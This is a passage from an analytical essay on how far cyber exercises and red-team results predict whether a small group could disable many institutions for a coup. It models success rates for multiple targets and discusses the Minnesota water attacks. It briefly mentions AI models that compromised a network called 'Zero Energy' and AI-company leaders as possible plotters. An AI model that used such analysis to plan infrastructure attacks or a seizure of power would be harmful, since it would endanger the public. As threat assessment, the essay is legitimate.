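| 1. Gain access to many targets | CISA's red teams, at one or two organisations at a time; the AI Security Institute, on ranges | Planners of GridEx, Cyber Storm and the Plum Island trials | Easier: publication favours successful intrusions. Harder: red teams have deadlines and can't bribe anyone |
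| 2. Stay hidden until the chosen day | CISA's red teams, for up to five months | Planners of Cyber Storm, who control the clues | Easier: most tests involve one organisation. Harder: Locked Shields defenders know the date |
| 3. Trigger the effects together | Nobody, on working institutions in an exercise | Planners of scripted exercises | Easier: the timing in a script never fails |
| 4. Turn intrusion into loss of service | Locked Shields teams, without published rates; the AI Security Institute, on simulated industrial controls | Planners of GridEx and Cyber Storm | Easier: GridEx scripts add physical attacks. Harder: CISA's red teams stop before doing damage |
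| 5. Spread the loss or sustain it | Operators on Plum Island, on a small grid | Planners of GridEx and National Level Exercise 2026 | Easier: planners want long outages. Harder: the Plum Island operators had specialists on hand |
| 6. Stop institutions deciding and communicating | Observers at Cyber Storm, for coordination only | Hardly anyone: most planners leave the players' communications working | Easier: many players are new to the plans. Harder: telephones work and the government is loyal |

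Assumed access is the most common of these biases and the easiest to correct. A scenario that starts with the attackers already inside can still provide evidence about what happens next, as long as readers don't mistake its result for the probability that the whole attack succeeds. If attackers would get inside 10 percent of the time, and would then cause serious damage 60 percent of the time, the probability of serious damage from the whole attack is 6 percent.

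Physical attacks are harder to separate out. When an exercise script combines drones or gunmen with malicious software, the result may be relevant to a coup by an army, which has soldiers, but it has little bearing on what cyberattacks alone could do.

Organisations that volunteer, such as the infrastructure organisation that asked CISA for the three-month test, could bias the results in either direction. A random sample would remove the problem, but only if most of the organisations selected agreed to take part.

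Sanitised reports can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on who edits them. One member of Downes-Martin's working group lists ways to rig a war game, including biased assumptions and reports that leave out unwelcome observations. A utility or an army with a reputation to protect would probably leave out its failures, which makes attackers look weaker. An agency that wants a bigger budget may emphasise the failures. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that the sponsor shouldn't play the defending side and that the defenders should be able to lose. GridEx meets neither condition, since utilities choose their own injects and the outage happens whatever they do. A training exercise doesn't need to meet them, but without them GridEx isn't a contest between attackers and defenders.

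Perla and McGrady use the term "sanitary fantasy" for the assumption that nobody on one's own side will misbehave, which is the kind of omission that matters most in a coup. Their example is a game about the Iraq war that leaves out anything like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because the designers couldn't bring themselves to imagine it. National exercises almost always assume a loyal government. A ministry would find it awkward to hold an exercise in which the minister is a traitor, and its staff would find it even more awkward to play in one. This omission probably makes the sixth step look harder than it would be, because players trust orders that they might have reason to doubt in a real coup. But it could make the step look easier if officials who suspected their leaders would refuse orders.

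### Ten targets

For an estimate of feasibility, the number of targets that have to fail and whether they fail for the same reason matter more than the drama that attracts attention to exercise scenarios.

Suppose a group attacks ten institutions and has an 80 percent chance of disabling each one, and that success or failure against one does not change its chances against the others. The chance of disabling all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. If the group needs only eight, its chance of success is about 0.68, the sum of the probabilities of disabling exactly eight (0.30), exactly nine (0.27) and all ten (0.11). Needing eight targets instead of ten therefore turns a plan that would probably fail into one that would probably work, with no change in the attackers' skill.

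Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all ten institutions share a flaw that lets the group disable them together. Otherwise the outcomes are independent, as before. The chance of disabling all ten becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.11, or 0.29. The table adds a weaker group, which has a 30 percent chance against each institution when there is no shared flaw.

| Chance against each institution without a shared flaw | Chance of a shared flaw | All ten fall | At least eight fall |
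|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.000006 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If disabling eight targets is enough, the shared flaw raises the strong group's chances modestly, from 68 to 74 percent. It raises the weak group's chances of disabling eight or more institutions from about one in 600 to one in five. A common-mode failure therefore matters most for the kind of attacker in the seizure-day claim, a small group that couldn't defeat many separate defences one at a time.

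The shared flaw raises the strong group's chance against any one institution from 80 to 84 percent, which accounts for part of the improvement. Ten independent targets at 84 percent would all fall with probability 0.17, so most of the rise from 0.11 to 0.29 comes from the targets falling together. If the group needs to disable only most of its targets, however, independence can help. Its chance of disabling at least eight would be 0.79 with independent targets at 84 percent, compared with 0.74 with the shared flaw.

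The "at least eight" condition also treats all ten targets as interchangeable. Suppose instead that three are indispensable to the plotters, perhaps the army's communications, the interior ministry and the capital's grid, and that they also need any five of the other seven. They still need at least eight in all, but for the strong group with independent targets the probability falls from 0.68 to 0.44. Defenders who know which targets are indispensable don't have to protect all ten equally well.

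A more dramatic exercise scenario would probably get more press coverage, but it is often less likely to happen. If the strong group had to disable 20 independent institutions instead of 10, its chance of disabling all of them would fall from 11 percent to about 1 percent.

The attacks on Minnesota's water systems are the best recent case of successful attacks on many real targets at once. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities* dates them to 26 and 27 July 2026 and reports that they disrupted operations in more than 30 communities. If the attack on each community had an independent 80 percent chance of success, all 30 would succeed about once in 800 tries. But the attackers may have tried many more systems and failed at most of them. Many of the affected systems also had the same kind of exposed hardware, so the successes may not have been independent. Nobody has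 published a full count of the attempts, so the case doesn't provide a success rate.

The Minnesota incident does provide some evidence about warnings. Tenable notes that four days before it, CISA and six other federal agencies had updated an advisory about attacks on internet-connected controllers in water, energy and government. Investigators haven't confirmed that the Minnesota attackers used the same method, but if they did, the public warning came too late to protect the remaining targets. Afterwards, CISA urged utilities to take exposed systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). If many utilities do so, plotters who had been saving that way in for a later date would lose many targets at once.

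If a state supplied the people and the preparation for these attacks, they are weaker evidence that a few people could have done the same on their own. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that suspicion has fallen on groups linked to Iran, but DiMolfetta found that a memo sent to the water industry mentioned Iran without directly presenting evidence that Iran was responsible for the Minnesota attack.

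### The case that exercises make the attack look too easy

A sceptic can start by discarding every outcome that planners scripted, which removes nearly all the large blackouts, spreading failures and weeks without power. The remaining evidence is much less alarming. A water operator contained three intrusions within 20 minutes. CISA's red teams have repeatedly taken over office networks, but they haven't shown that this access would stop a service. When attackers knocked out controllers at dozens of real water systems, CISA judged that none of the attacks caused significant disruption.

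The measured results also come from one target, or a few at most, but the plan has to work against many. The group would have to stay hidden in all of them, set off the attacks on schedule, stop services that staff can run by hand, and keep those services down even though engineers have ended real outages within a day. Each of these steps could fail separately, and the group can't postpone the coup once troops are moving.

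On this reading, AI's success on Zero Energy has limited significance because nobody was defending the network. Defenders also learn from each attack. Jones reports that support for stricter oversight and more money for water utilities has grown since July. A weakness that a red team found in 2023 may no longer exist by the time plotters try to use it.

This argument is strong against a plan that needs many different institutions to fail for a long time, but weaker if the targets share a flaw or the plotters need only a few hours of confusion.

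### The case that exercises make it look too hard

The same results can also support the opposite reading if we give more weight to what the rules prevented. CISA's red teams took over office networks without bribing or threatening anyone, though they sometimes started with access that employees had given them. Only one of the five organisations detected them unaided. An insider in a coup might start with better access than the red teams obtained, and might also be in charge of the people investigating the intrusion.

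Many of the results also predate the attackers they are supposed to represent. Red-team results from 2022 and 2023 provide little evidence about attackers who could target fifty institutions at once using AI models like the two that compromised Zero Energy.

The strongest evidence against the feasibility of large attacks comes from outages that ended within hours. But coup plotters might need to disable only the institutions that could contradict them, and only for a few hours. In exercises, the players' telephones work and their superiors are loyal, so exercises rarely test the conditions in which a short outage would help plotters most. Organisers may also leave the worst failures out of their reports to protect participants' reputations.

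This reading is most convincing for a head of state, a general or the leaders of an AI company. It relies heavily on things nobody has measured, and attackers might have failed the tests that the exercises left out. An exercise with a disloyal minister might find that officials call each other, compare notes and refuse to cooperate.

### Where the two readings make different predictions

Both sides can accept the published results and still disagree, because they expect different results from tests that nobody has carried out or published. These tests would have high likelihood ratios, meaning that their results would be much more likely on one reading than on the other.

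The first disagreement is about how many important institutions would miss an intruder. The sceptic expects the water operator to be fairly typical of them, and the other side expects the government body to be. No-notice tests of a random sample would help to settle this, and the exact rate would matter a great deal. If 90 percent of institutions missed an intruder, ten independent ones would all miss it about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent of the time if half did.

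CISA's simultaneous tests were a start on finding out whether institutions fail independently, but two organisations are too few to establish how far success against one predicts success against another. In a larger set of tests, one red team could try to enter a bank, a ministry, a telephone company and a utility in the same city. The sceptic would expect the team to need a new approach for each, while the other side would expect it to reuse the same office software, cloud provider or supplier's account. Listing the products that the four institutions share would be a useful first step and wouldn't require any intrusion.

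The readings also differ on how often attackers who gain access go on to cause an outage. CCDCOE could publish how many Locked Shields attacks stopped a service and for how long, without naming the teams. The Department of Energy could do the same for Liberty Eclipse, which uses real equipment. If experienced operators usually kept services running by hand, attackers' success on office networks would matter much less. Any such test would need defenders who are present and allowed to act, because the sceptic's main objection to the AI results is that nobody was defending.

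The two sides still disagree about how long leaders could stay in contact, and whether they would obey the wrong person if they couldn't. The sceptic expects generators, radios and personal contacts to keep enough people in touch, while the other side expects a few hours without contact to be decisive. NERC's report on GridEx VIII lists improvements for GridEx IX in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. Another could be to remove the players' usual telephones and email and record how long each control centre takes to reach its neighbours. A government could run the same test on its own ministries in an evening, starting by checking whether the defence minister can reach the head of the army.
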